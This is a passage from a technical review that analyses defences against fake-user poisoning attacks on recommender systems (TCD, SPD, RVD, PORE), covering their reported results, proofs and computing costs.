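where C is the target hit ratio without an attack, A the ratio under attack and D the ratio under attack with the defence. A value of 1 means that the defence cancels the attack, 0 means that it does nothing and a negative value means that it makes matters worse.

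Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result in their survey when they tested MF against a bandwagon attack on MIND news clicks. They measured the target's NDCG, which a good defence keeps low.

| Defence | Target's NDCG@20 under attack | Ordinary NDCG@20, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.69 |
| APT | 0.046 | 0.65 |
| APR | 0.026 | 0.70 |
| PamaCF | 0.006 | 0.71 |

This result comes from a single attack on a single dataset, and the survey's lead author also developed PamaCF. The MF model was barely trained. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of epochs because, with more training, the target hardly appeared under any defence and they could not compare the defences. In their separate test of accidental clicks on MIND, MF had an NDCG of 4.57 on clean data, over six times as high as in this test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how APT would perform on a deployed recommender.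 SharpAP, one of the newer attacks covered later, provides a further test.

An operator could add the artificial users APT produces to any recommender's training data. But users who lower MF's error may not lower an autoencoder's, and plain item-based similarity has no loss from which to estimate influence. Estimating influence can also take a lot of computation. With 128 numbers for each user and film, MF on the million-rating MovieLens dataset has about 1.2 million parameters. The full Hessian would have about 1.6 trillion entries, so any practical version has to approximate it.

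### TCD: ratings on which two models agree

Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*, attribute much of recommenders' vulnerability to a shortage of genuine data. Their method, Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), deletes nothing and fills some of the gaps in the rating table with predictions. It trains three models, which in their experiments were all MF with 128 numbers per vector. All three start with one to four epochs on the same ratings. Each later round works like this:

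1. Models 2 and 3 predict every missing rating.
2. TCD rounds the predictions to whole stars.
3. Wherever the two rounded predictions match, TCD adds that rating to model 1's training data as a pseudo-rating.
4. Model 1 trains on the real ratings and the pseudo-ratings.
5. Models 2 and 3 each take a turn in the same way. The next round starts again from the real ratings.

The next table shows step 3 with invented predictions, after an attacker has promoted a film.

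| Missing rating | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pseudo-rating for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, promoted film | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3 stars |
| Eva, promoted film | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 stars |
| Finn, another film | 2.4 | 2.6 | none |
| Gus, another film | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4 stars |

Dan's pseudo-rating works against the attack, but Eva's helps it, because a prediction that the attack has inflated becomes training data for another model. Agreement after rounding is also a crude measure of confidence, since Finn's two predictions do not count as agreeing although they differ by only 0.2 stars, while Gus's do although they differ by 0.8.

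Pseudo-ratings can easily outnumber real ones. The smaller MovieLens dataset, ML-100K, has 100,000 ratings and almost 1.5 million gaps, so if two models agreed on half the gaps, there would be over seven pseudo-ratings for every real one. That many pseudo-ratings can do a lot of good or harm. In the earlier example of a film with 5 honest ratings and 30 fake ones, adding 900 pseudo-ratings of three stars would lower the mean from 4.57 to 3.06, but adding 900 of five stars would raise it to 4.98.

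Wang and colleagues tested TCD on FilmTrust, ML-100K and the million-rating MovieLens dataset (ML-1M). Fake users made up 3 per cent of the user base, and the attackers could see 40 per cent of the data. On average, TCD cut the effect of five attacks by over 88 per cent for randomly chosen targets and over 82 per cent for unpopular targets, which had fewer than five ratings. Without a defence, an average attack on ML-1M put the unpopular targets in the top 50 for 86.0 per cent of users. The figure was 85.9 per cent with adversarial training on the model's parameters and 3.1 per cent with TCD.

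TCD also made recommendations more accurate. On ML-100K, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 50 rose from about 20 to 29 per cent. TCD's weakest result against a successful attack was on FilmTrust, against TNA, an attack based on influence estimates. TNA put random targets into 54.6 per cent of lists without a defence and 40.9 per cent with TCD. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* introduced TNA in 2020.

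TCD needs models that predict ratings, but they don't have to be MF, and TCD doesn't change how they work. AutoRec or item-based similarity could also supply the predictions, though Wang and colleagues tested neither. TCD is harder to apply to clicks, because rounding leaves only 0 and 1. Since most people would click very few items, the models' predictions would mostly agree on 0, and TCD would fill the table with supposed dislikes, which is the problem that BPR avoids.

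The operator serves recommendations from only one of the three models, so this doesn't add to users' waiting time, but training is much slower. If two models agreed on half the gaps in ML-100K, each round of training all three models would use about 25 times as many examples as a round of ordinary MF. ML-1M has 21 million gaps, and Wang and colleagues used a random 20 per cent of its pseudo-ratings to save time. A service with 100 million users and a million products would have about 100 trillion gaps, so it could check only a tiny sample.

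### An attack trained against TCD

The follow-up paper, *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, adds two attacks. One of them, CoAttack, starts with fake users whose ratings imitate the distribution of real ones. It trains a recommender on the mixed data for one epoch, then adjusts the model and all the fake ratings together to reduce the sum of the ordinary training loss and a loss that falls as the target item rises in users' recommendation lists. Finally, it keeps each fake user's highest predicted ratings and rounds them to whole stars.

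The game-based version, GCoAttack, replaces the single recommender with TCD's three models and their pseudo-ratings. The attack is adaptive because the attacker optimises the fake users while the defence is running. The table shows the percentage of users with a target in their top 50 under GCoAttack. "Adversarial training" disturbs the model's parameters, as APR does.

| Dataset and targets | No attack | No defence | Adversarial training | TCD |
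|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 20.7 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 17.2 |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 3.6 |
| ML-100K, random | 5.4 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 10.3 |
| ML-100K, unpopular | 0 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.7 |
| ML-1M, random | 0 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 36.6 |
| ML-1M, unpopular | 0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 86.4 |

On the two small datasets, TCD holds up very well against an attack designed to beat it. On ML-1M it largely fails, and random targets reach more people with TCD than with no defence. (The paper also gives the undefended figure as 26.6 per cent, which matches its result for an attacker who sees only 20 per cent of the data. TCD does worse than that too.)

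An attack does not seem to need knowledge of TCD to succeed against it. CoAttack, which ignores TCD, does nearly as well against it on ML-1M, reaching 35.9 per cent of users with random targets and 80.5 per cent with unpopular ones. An older optimised attack on deep-learning recommenders reached only 8.4 and 14.4 per cent. TCD's good results on this dataset therefore depended on the choice of attacks in the original tests. The 2024 paper repeats the earlier averages of 88 and 82 per cent, even though it tests three more attacks.

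An operator monitoring accuracy would not have noticed the failure. While GCoAttack was succeeding with random targets on ML-1M, TCD's hit ratio on held-out films was 12.4 per cent, higher than the 10.3 per cent for plain MF without an attack.

### Do models trained on the same poisoned data err differently?

TCD treats agreement between two models as a sign that a prediction is right. This works only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If poisoning skews all of them the same way, they will also agree on the ratings the attacker wants, and TCD will treat those ratings as right.

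Some evidence suggests that models err differently on accidental noise. Zhang and colleagues describe DeCA, a method that relies on different models making similar predictions for clean data and varied ones for noisy data. When they added 10 per cent random misclicks to the MIND data, DeCA raised MF's NDCG from 3.55 to 4.21. Random misclicks have no common pattern, so one model may fit a misclick that another does not. But fake users who all promote the same item create a pattern that every model can learn.

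TCD's three models also have little to make them differ, since they share a design and start from the same ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, each model should start from a different subset of the ratings. They decided against this because rating data is so sparse that many users would have almost no ratings left. They instead rely on different pseudo-ratings to make the models diverge, but the models themselves generate those pseudo-ratings. Ensembles with provable guarantees, which come later, train their models on different subsets.

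The attacks in the TCD papers optimise fake users against a surrogate model, and they work only because the operator's model shares the surrogate's errors. Fake users that mislead the operator's model will probably also mislead three similar models trained on identical data. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Infusion*, by Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, found that the effects of small changes to training data, designed to alter a model's behaviour, carried over between architectures, though it tested image and language models rather than recommenders.

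Fully trained MF models make largely the same errors under the AUSH attack, which trains a neural network to imitate real profiles. On ML-1M, AUSH put unpopular targets into 98.1 per cent of users' lists. If two separately trained models both gave that result, at least 96 per cent of users would have the target in both lists.

Yet TCD cut AUSH's success to 3.4 per cent. The most likely explanation is that TCD adds pseudo-ratings before the models have learned the fake ratings. On ML-1M, it starts after two epochs, when the models may still predict an ordinary rating for a film with few ratings. Training on the pseudo-ratings would then keep that prediction ordinary. Even with only 20 per cent of the pseudo-ratings in use, a film could receive up to about 1,200 of them, compared with 181 fake ratings. If this explanation is right, TCD depends more on the models not having learned the attack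 yet than on their making different errors.

This explanation would also account for some of the failures. CoAttack and GCoAttack start optimising the fake ratings after a single epoch, so they may influence the models before the pseudo-ratings have much effect. On FilmTrust, AUSH put random targets into 18.1 per cent of lists without a defence and 23.9 per cent with TCD. Wang and colleagues suspect that AUSH's fake profiles lead to false pseudo-ratings because they are so close to real ones. TCD would be especially risky with LightGCN, which tends to learn fake data first. Recording the pseudo-ratings that target items receive in each round would test the explanation directly.

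### SPD: replacing clicks during adversarial training

Long, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, combine corrected data with VAT, Zhang and colleagues' method of giving larger disturbances to the users whom the model fits best. (They sometimes call it "virtual adversarial training", which is the name of a different method.) Their framework, SPD, adds a step at the end of each training epoch:

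1. Give every user a vulnerability score, which is higher for users with a lower training loss.
2. Select the 1 per cent of users with the highest scores.
3. Replace their clicks with the items that the current model ranks highest for them. In the tests, 25 items worked best.
4. Continue adversarial training on the changed data.

The reasoning behind step 3 is doubtful. Long and colleagues say that it removes poisoned clicks from vulnerable users' histories, but in their tests the attacker only adds fake accounts and doesn't change genuine users' histories. If the selected users are genuine, SPD replaces real clicks with predictions from a poisoned model. Some of the selected users may well be fake, since fake data can have an unusually low loss. But a model that has learned a fake user's clicks will probably rank the target highly for that user, so SPD would put the target back into the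 user's history.

SPD's results are nevertheless good. Long and colleagues used the same four attacks as the VAT paper, with 1 per cent fake users, on Gowalla and Yelp. They report that SPD reduced the attacks' success by 64 per cent on average compared with VAT. On Gowalla, the gains in individual tests varied greatly in practical importance:

| Model and attack | Users reached with VAT | Users reached with SPD | Approximate number of people |
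|---|---|---|---|
| MF, DP | 0.028% | 0.006% | 8 → 2 |
| LightGCN, Rev | 0.456% | 0.026% | 136 → 8 |

The number of people is calculated by assuming 29,858 users, as in the earlier Gowalla tests. The 79 per cent improvement on MF amounts to about six people, so the LightGCN result is much stronger evidence. SPD also outperformed VAT when fake users rose to 2 and 3 per cent of the total, and its results worsened less than VAT's.

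Recommendations with SPD were slightly less accurate than with VAT but more accurate than with plain MF. On clean Gowalla data, the hit ratio at K = 20 was 12.8 per cent with SPD and 11.4 per cent with plain MF.

An experiment that removed one component at a time shows how much SPD depends on adversarial training. Without the disturbances, replacing clicks increased the share of users reached by the targets of a random attack on MF from 0.15 per cent, the figure for undefended MF, to 1.64 per cent, or about 490 people. One would expect this if the model sometimes ranks the target among a user's top 25 items, because SPD then records a click on the target and the next epoch of training strengthens the mistake. Adversarial training presumably keeps the target out of most of those lists, so the replacements reinforce better rankings.

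Replacing clicks needs only a loss for each user and a ranking of items, which many models could supply. But this step is harmful without disturbances, and VAT's disturbances act on user and item embeddings, so SPD as a whole is no more model-agnostic than VAT. SPD should take only a little longer to run than VAT, because ranking the catalogue for 1 per cent of users once per epoch takes much less computation than an extra gradient at every training step. Long and colleagues do not report timings.

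The settings may be harder to choose in practice. Long and colleagues picked 25 items because that number gave the best protection against the Rev attack, one of the four in their main tests, but an operator would not know which attack to tune for. Recommendations also became less accurate than the clean baseline when the share of users whose clicks were replaced exceeded about 3 per cent.

Long and colleagues present SPD as a defence against adaptive attacks, but none of the four attacks in their tests used knowledge of SPD. An adaptive attacker could try to get the target into the top 25 for the best-fitted users before the disturbances push it out. If that worked, SPD would add the false clicks itself.

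## Retraining on similar users before each recommendation

Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD) adjusts the finished model each time someone needs recommendations. It leaves the original data and training unchanged, whereas TCD and SPD change the data that a recommender learns from. Xu, Wu and Lian propose RVD in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* because they consider earlier defences too narrow. In their view, filters remove only very abnormal profiles, least trimmed squares and robust MF (Bampis and colleagues' projective method) work only with factorisation, and APR prepares a model for a different threat.

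### How RVD works

The operator trains the recommender as usual, on data that may include fake users, and saves a copy of its parameters. RVD then takes these steps for each user:

1. Measure the distance between this user's embedding and every other user's.
2. Select the k users at the smallest distance.
3. Train the model a little further on the data of those k users only.
4. Rank the items for this user with the adjusted model.
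5. Restore the saved parameters before moving on to the next user.

As written, the algorithm counts the user as their own nearest neighbour, so a k of 12 means the user and 11 others. Xu and his co-authors reason that fake users are rare in the whole dataset and will be even rarer among any one user's neighbours, so the extra training should weaken the fake data's influence.

The toy example with Ana, Ben and one fake user shows when this works. Suppose a neighbourhood contains everyone with the same number as the user, and RVD retrains only the film's number. Dan's number is 1, like Ben's. Ida is a new user who has not rated the film, and her number is 2, like Ana's and the fake user's. The table gives the film's predicted rating in stars.

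| User | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, RVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Ida | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

RVD cancels the attack for Dan, whose neighbourhood contains no fake user. It strengthens the attack for Ida, because the fake user is one of only two people in Ida's neighbourhood who have rated the film.

So RVD depends on fake users being scarce near genuine ones, and Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they are. They motivate RVD with the plots mentioned earlier, which often show fake users among genuine ones. But they explain their good results on the smaller MovieLens dataset by saying that fake users lie in a distant region of the embedding space. If that were generally true, a simple detector could find the fake users.

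On ML-1M, adding 3 per cent fake users makes about 181 of the 6,221 accounts fake. If they were evenly mixed in, about 28 per cent of users would have at least one among their 11 neighbours. Yet with MF, RVD cut the targets' hit ratio to below 5 per cent in six of seven attacks, so either fake users are less common among neighbours than even mixing implies, or one fake neighbour is usually not enough to spoil the retraining. This rough calculation suggests that the explanation varies between attacks.

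### Seven attacks on matrix factorisation

The experiments used ML-100K, ML-1M, FilmTrust (796 users) and Yelp (14,575 users). Each attack added about 3 per cent fake users, who rated as many items as the average user and promoted five unpopular target items that were in nobody's recommendation list before the attack. The attackers knew all the data, the model and its parameters, but the defender did not know the attack or the targets.

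The tests covered random and average attacks, AUSH, TNA, PGA (the optimised attack by Li's group), and two attacks from Wu and colleagues, MixRand and MixInf. The paper describes its "average" attack as giving completely random ratings to the camouflage items, which is not the usual definition. MixRand blends the ratings of two genuine users into one fake profile and adds top ratings for the targets. MixInf is Wu and colleagues' Infmix attack, which keeps only the most harmful of these blends.

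The next table gives the targets' hit ratios at K = 50 for MF on ML-1M, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | APR | Least trimmed squares | Robust MF | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.6 | 2.9 | 67.1 | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 99.8 | 50.1 | 59.9 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| PGA | 92.8 | 45.3 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 0.4 |
| TNA | 99.8 | 46.2 | 79.9 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| AUSH | 99.9 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
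| MixRand | 100.0 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| MixInf | 100.0 | 99.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 56.4 |

RVD was the best defence against every attack except MixInf, which put the average target in more than half of users' lists. Robust MF was much more consistent. An attacker who could try all seven attacks and use the most effective one would reach 56.4 per cent of users against RVD but only 21.4 per cent against robust MF.

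The effectiveness of APR and least trimmed squares varied widely between attacks. APR almost stopped the random attack but did nothing against MixInf. Least trimmed squares limited PGA to 19.7 per cent but had no effect on MixRand.

Six of the seven figures for least trimmed squares are very close to a multiple of 20 per cent. Since there were five targets, each one was probably in nearly everyone's list or almost nobody's, so one target got through under PGA and all five under MixRand. Trimming tends to be all-or-nothing for each film, depending on whether the film has enough honest ratings. The differences between attacks may therefore be due as much to the choice of films as to the attacks themselves, and five films are a small sample.

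The ranking of the defences also changes between datasets. The next table shows the average hit ratio over the seven attacks, with the highest in brackets.

| Dataset | No defence | APR | Least trimmed squares | Robust MF | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 98.6 (100.0) | 54.4 (99.5) | 55.2 (100.0) | 13.7 (21.4) | 9.0 (56.4) |
| ML-100K | 98.9 (99.8) | 77.5 (97.3) | 22.4 (39.9) | 2.2 (2.6) | 9.1 (29.4) |
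| FilmTrust | 75.9 (90.0) | 50.9 (79.4) | 36.3 (90.3) | 80.3 (86.5) | 47.8 (89.1) |

Robust MF was clearly the best defence on ML-100K but was harmful on FilmTrust, where it raised the success of PGA from 54.2 to 85.9 per cent. RVD had the lowest hit ratio in only 4 of the 14 tests on these two datasets, although the paper's text puts it first in over half of them. On FilmTrust, RVD cut the success of the random attack from 69.0 to 10.8 per cent but barely affected TNA, MixInf or MixRand, which all reached at least 84.9 per cent of users.

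The figures for MF on Yelp are unreliable. The paper gives RVD's hit ratios as 16.2, 14.8, 17.0, 19.8, 17.0, 18.5 and 17.9 per cent, but another table gives the same seven numbers, in the same order, for the accuracy of undefended MF on ML-100K. One of the two rows must be a copying error. The Yelp row is perhaps more likely to be wrong, because hit ratios usually vary more than this between attacks. If so, the paper has no valid result for RVD with MF on its largest dataset.

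Even the undefended results are hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the RVD paper, likewise attacked MF on FilmTrust with 3 per cent fake users and unpopular targets. A random attack put the targets into at most 0.5 per cent of top-50 lists, and AUSH into at most 9.2 per cent. In the RVD paper, the figures are 69.0 and 86.4 per cent. The choice of targets or the training settings must affect the results a great deal, so a defence that works well in one set-up may face a very different problem in another.

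### Results on other models

RVD's claim to be a general defence rests mainly on tests with three other models: AutoRec, CDAE and NSVD, a form of factorisation that builds a user's vector from the items the user has rated. Across the four datasets, RVD lowered the hit ratio in all 84 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and brought it below 20 per cent in 71 of them. None of the other general defences covered so far has results on such varied models.

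The next table gives the highest hit ratio that any of the seven attacks achieved against RVD, with k in brackets. The lists contain 50 items, or 500 on Yelp.

| Model | ML-100K | ML-1M | FilmTrust | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 29.4% (12) | 56.4% (12) | 89.1% (650) | unreliable (100) |
| NSVD | 5.3% (25) | 33.4% (70) | 7.6% (7) | 74.3% (900) |
| AutoRec | 13.7% (12) | 3.8% (12) | 11.7% (12) | 0.2% (100) |
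| CDAE | 19.5% (12) | 12.8% (12) | 23.2% (12) | 91.9% (200) |

Xu and colleagues observe that the two neural networks, AutoRec and CDAE, are generally easier to defend, possibly because they learn better representations of users. AutoRec's results fit this observation, but CDAE on Yelp has the worst result in the table.

MixInf or MixRand was the most successful attack in 13 of the 15 reliable combinations. In the other two, no attack reached 8 per cent. One would expect this from how RVD works, because a blend of two genuine users' ratings lies between them, so the fake user is likely to be close to genuine users and enter their neighbourhoods. On most models, MixRand did about as well as MixInf, so blending seems to matter more than choosing the most harmful profiles. MF on ML-1M is an exception, where MixRand reached 4.2 per cent and MixInf reached 56.4 per cent.

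RVD often made recommendations more accurate too. On ML-1M, averaged over the attacks, the share of held-out films that appeared in users' lists rose from 7.2 to 8.9 per cent with MF and from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent with AutoRec, but fell from 15.5 to 13.9 per cent with NSVD. On FilmTrust, the share fell by two to three percentage points with MF and NSVD.

Xu and his co-authors suggest that accuracy rises because RVD cleans up the effects of the fake data and because the model can concentrate on one neighbourhood. The cleaning can hardly explain AutoRec's gain of 150 per cent, since attacks of the same size with random targets lowered MF's accuracy by only 3 to 18 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests on ML-1M. AutoRec is a different model, but so large a gain suggests that the original model had not trained enough, or that it benefits greatly from extra training on each user's own history.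 The RVD paper gives accuracy only for poisoned data, so it does not show how RVD would affect accuracy for an operator who is not under attack.

The tests do not include graph models. With LightGCN, the operator would also have to remove distant users from the graph during the extra training, or fake users among them would still affect the embeddings. RVD also needs user embeddings, so it does not suit the best version of AutoRec or plain item-based similarity. For item-based similarity, an operator could recompute the similarities from the nearest users' ratings, but that would be a new, untested method.

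### Is the neighbourhood really a neighbourhood?

RVD adds one main setting, k, whose best value ranges from 7 for NSVD on FilmTrust to 900 for NSVD on Yelp. Dataset size doesn't explain the variation, because the best values on FilmTrust, the smallest dataset, are 7, 12 and 650 for different models.

With a k of 650 on FilmTrust, the neighbourhood contains about four fifths of all accounts, so RVD works more like deleting the most distant fifth of accounts, a different fifth for each person, than like retraining on similar users. This would explain why it helped against random profiles, which probably lie far from most genuine users, but failed against the blended ones. It also means RVD shares the main weakness of detectors in this setting.

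Xu and colleagues kept k the same across attacks for each model and dataset, which is fairer than tuning it for every attack. They report that results were fairly stable over a reasonable range of k, and worse when k was very large or very small. But an operator has to find that range without knowing the attack, the same difficulty as choosing the size of APR's disturbances. A k that works against simulated random profiles might fail against blended ones.

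The experiments also don't show how much the choice of neighbours matters, because they vary k but never compare neighbours with k randomly chosen users. On ML-1M, 72 per cent of random groups of 11 accounts would contain no fake user, so retraining on random users might also weaken an attack. If this worked nearly as well, the operator could skip the search for neighbours, and blended profiles would lose the advantage of being similar to real users.

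### What the proofs cover

Xu and colleagues describe RVD as machine unlearning, removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Their three-step proof uses L for the steepest slope the loss can have, and m and M for its smallest and largest curvature.

1. Removing one of n users moves the best parameters by at most 2L / (m × n).
2. Removing users one at a time until only k are left moves them by at most about (2L / m) × ln(n / k).
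3. Each training step on the k users multiplies the remaining distance to their best parameters by at most γ = (M − m) / (M + m).

After I steps, the distance is therefore at most about

(2L / m) × γ^I × ln(n / k)

If M is ten times m, γ is 9/11, and 20 steps remove 98 per cent of the distance. The paper turns this into a bound on the loss but prints M in the denominator. M belongs in the numerator, because the last step of the proof multiplies by it. A second theorem covers losses with no minimum curvature by adding a regularising term, which leaves an error that more training cannot remove.

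The theorems show that the model approaches the one that would result from training on the k neighbours alone, and how fast the influence of all other users fades under RVD. They do not distinguish genuine users from fake ones, so they hold even if half of the neighbours are fake.

Complete forgetting would not be desirable either. Twelve users of ML-1M have about 2,000 ratings between them, far too few to learn vectors for 3,706 films. In MF with the usual λ term, the best vector for a film that none of the 12 has rated is zero, so its predicted rating would fall and only films that the neighbours had rated could get high predictions. This would keep an unpopular target off people's lists, and may be part of the reason that RVD works. But it would also push down genuine niche films, and a fake neighbour would be especially harmful because it would probably be the only user in the group to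 have rated the target. In practice, RVD depends on stopping long before the point that the theorems describe.

The theorems also require a convex loss, so they cover none of the four models in the experiments. A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two settings of the parameters is never above the average of its values at those settings. Xu and colleagues call this requirement reasonable because designers usually choose convex losses for recommenders, but minimising MF's squared error over both sets of vectors is a nonconvex problem, as *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) notes. For example, if p × q predicts a rating of 1, the loss is zero at p = q = 1 and at p = q = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at p = q = 0. NSVD also multiplies learned vectors, and AutoRec and CDAE are neural networks, so their losses are not convex either.

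The problem would disappear for MF if RVD held the users' vectors fixed and retrained only the items' vectors, because the loss would then be convex and the λ term would provide the minimum curvature. The paper does not test this version.

Research on unlearning suggests another change, which is to retrain from an earlier checkpoint instead of the current model. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) studies a similar procedure that deletes known data, takes a few training steps from the current model and adds random noise. It proves that, for convex models, the result is statistically almost indistinguishable from full retraining. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) compares this with rewinding, which continues training from a checkpoint saved earlier, without the deleted data. It finds rewinding more suitable for nonconvex losses, where training that starts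 from the final model can get stuck.

RVD starts from the final model. An operator could instead save an earlier checkpoint and retrain it on each user's neighbours. But this might not help with LightGCN, which tends to learn fake data early, so the checkpoint could already contain much of the attack.

### Time per recommendation

RVD moves the cost of the defence from training to recommendation. Xu and colleagues timed it on Yelp:

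| Model | Seconds per user without RVD | Seconds per user with RVD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 0.007 | 0.056 | 8 times |
| NSVD | 0.169 | 0.595 | 3.5 times |
| AutoRec | 0.007 | 0.131 | 19 times |
| CDAE | 0.162 | 1.268 | 8 times |

They consider the delay negligible for a single user. That is fair for MF, but CDAE's 1.3-second wait would be noticeable on most websites. The total computing time matters more to a large service. Producing one list a day for 100 million users would take 65 machines running around the clock instead of 8 with MF, and about 1,470 instead of 190 with CDAE.

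These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the extra time needed to find neighbours among 100 million users rather than Yelp's 14,575. RVD compares each user with all the others and sorts the distances, so the search takes longer as the service grows. A server that handles many requests at once would also need separate copies of the parameters it adjusts for each user.

The paper proposes several ways to save time. The operator could store each user's neighbours and update them only occasionally, since embeddings change slowly, or use a data structure that finds near neighbours without checking every user. The paper also suggests sending the model and the neighbours' ratings to the user's device and doing the extra training there. This would be a bad idea on most services, because it would reveal other people's rating histories and give the model to anyone with an account, including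 the attacker.

### Combining RVD with other defences

RVD acts only after training, so an operator can add it to a model that already has another defence. Xu and colleagues report that adding it to robust MF lowered the targets' hit ratio in every case. On ML-100K under AUSH, for example, the hit ratio was 2.5 per cent with robust MF alone, 6.9 per cent with RVD on ordinary MF, and zero with the two combined. Adding RVD to least trimmed squares helped in most cases. Xu and colleagues think trimming makes unlearning harder because it makes the loss less convex. Neither combination reduced accuracy much.

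The gain is plausible because the methods act at different points. A robust loss can reduce the influence of fake ratings on the shared item vectors, so RVD starts its retraining from a less distorted model. But most of the reported comparisons test another defence with and without RVD. When the other defence is weak, as least trimmed squares was against MixRand, RVD could account for all of the improvement. An operator choosing between RVD alone and a combination needs to know how much the other defence adds to RVD, and the difference in the AUSH example is too small to settle that.

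### Attacks that take RVD into account

None of the seven attacks adapted to RVD, although the attackers knew everything about the recommender itself. TCD also looked strong in similar tests, but largely failed on ML-1M when the attacker optimised against it.

An attacker who knew about RVD would try to place fake users among the nearest neighbours of as many people as possible. On ML-1M with a k of 12, each of the 181 fake users would have to be a neighbour of about 33 people for everyone to have a fake neighbour. This is three times the average, since a typical account is a neighbour of about 11 people. It may not be difficult to achieve, because accounts near the centre of a cluster are often close to many others, and blending genuine profiles tends to produce such accounts. MixInf succeeded against MF without any attempt to exploit this.

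Almost all the evidence for RVD still comes from the paper that proposed it. In later work, Wang and colleagues compared TCD only with versions of adversarial training, even though two of these researchers had helped to develop RVD. Zhang and colleagues compared VAT with APR, GraphRfi and a denoising method, among others, but not with RVD. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) introduces the SharpAP attack and tests it against three defences, but not against RVD.

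## Guarantees that hold for any attack

Most of the evidence for the defences so far comes from attacks that were not designed to evade them. A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of fake users can do only a limited amount of damage, whatever ratings they submit. The proof therefore covers adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues treat certifiable training as a separate category in their survey.

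### PORE: a vote among many recommenders

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, turn bagging into a certified defence:

1. Draw s users at random and take all their ratings.
2. Train a base recommender on those ratings alone, using any algorithm.
3. Let it propose one or more items to each user in the subset. Users outside the subset get no proposals from it.
4. Repeat with new random subsets, up to 100,000 times.
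5. Recommend to each user the N items that the base recommenders proposed to that user most often.

The operator can even pick a different algorithm at random for each subset. TCD also relies on agreement between models, but it has no guarantee.

Jia and colleagues illustrate the vote with four genuine users, one fake user and one recommendation per person. If a single recommender learns from everyone's ratings, the fake user changes user 1's recommendation from item 5 to item 4, and user 3's from item 1 to item 2. The next table shows the proposals of four base recommenders that each learn from two users.

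| Subset | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 2 and 4 | none | item 5 | none | item 3 |
| Users 1 and 3 | item 5 | none | item 1 | none |
| Users 2 and 3 | none | item 5 | item 1 | none |
| User 3 and the fake user | none | none | item 2 | none |
| Result of the vote | item 5 | item 5 | item 1 | item 3 |

The fake user gets one vote for item 2, but user 3 has two votes for item 1 from subsets without the fake user. All four genuine users keep their original recommendations.

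### What PORE guarantees

PORE is "(e, r)-provably robust" for a user if the user's top N recommendations always contain at least r items from a given set, even if an attacker adds up to e fake users with any ratings. Jia and colleagues call r the certified intersection size. If the set is the N items that PORE recommends without an attack, at least r of them stay in the top N under attack. If the set is the user's held-out items, r/N is a lower bound on precision, the fraction of recommended items that the user actually chose.

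The guarantee holds even against a white-box attacker whose fake users each rate the entire catalogue. The proof works like this:

1. A subset without fake users is clean. Its recommender proposes the same items as before the attack, because its data has not changed.
2. With n genuine users, a random subset is clean with probability τ = C(n, s) / C(n + e, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users out of n. An item with a vote share of p before the attack therefore keeps a share of at least τ × p.
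3. In the worst case, the attacker decides what every other subset proposes.
4. To leave fewer than r of the chosen items in the top N, the attacker must get at least N − r + 1 other items level with or above the r-th most popular chosen item. This means splitting the tampered votes among them.
5. If no split can achieve this, at least r of the chosen items survive. The certified intersection size is the largest r that passes this test.

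When each base recommender proposes one item, the test in step 5 is whether

τ × p > (τ × P + t) / c

for at least one c between 1 and N − r + 1. Here p is the r-th chosen item's vote share before the attack, and t is the share of subsets that contain both this user and a fake user. P is the combined vote share of c rivals, the weakest c among the N − r + 1 strongest items outside the chosen set.

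Finding the exact vote shares would require training a model on every possible subset, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 users out of 943. Jia and colleagues instead train models on a sample of subsets and calculate statistical limits on the true shares, set so that the chance of a wrong r for even one user is at most 0.1 per cent. The theorem applies to the vote across all possible subsets, so a service that runs only a sample could get a different result by chance when two items have almost equal support.

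The calculation also has to start from clean ratings. An operator can use it to find out how much damage future fake users could do, but not to certify data that may already contain fake users.

### How many subsets stay clean

If an attacker adds 10 fake users to the 943 genuine ones in ML-100K, the probability that a random subset of 100 users is clean is

853/953 × 852/952 × … × 844/944 ≈ 0.33

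For subsets of 200 users the probability is 0.09, and for subsets of 300 it is 0.02.

Suppose Dan is one of the 943 users and each base recommender proposes one film, the paper's default. With subsets of 100, 33 per cent of the votes on what to recommend to Dan come from clean subsets and 67 per cent from tampered ones. If the clean votes divide equally among three films that Dan likes, each film gets 11 per cent. To remove one of them, the attacker must get eight other films to that level, but 67 per cent split eight ways is only 8.4 per cent each. If the clean votes divide equally among four films, each gets 8.3 per cent, and the attacker needs only seven other films and can give each 9.5 per cent. The guarantee for Dan therefore cannot exceed three films.

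In general, r must be less than (N + 1) times the clean share of the user's votes. The next table gives the highest possible r for a list of ten films on ML-100K, assuming the clean votes are split as favourably as possible.

| Users per subset | 1 fake user | 3 fake users | 5 fake users | 10 fake users |
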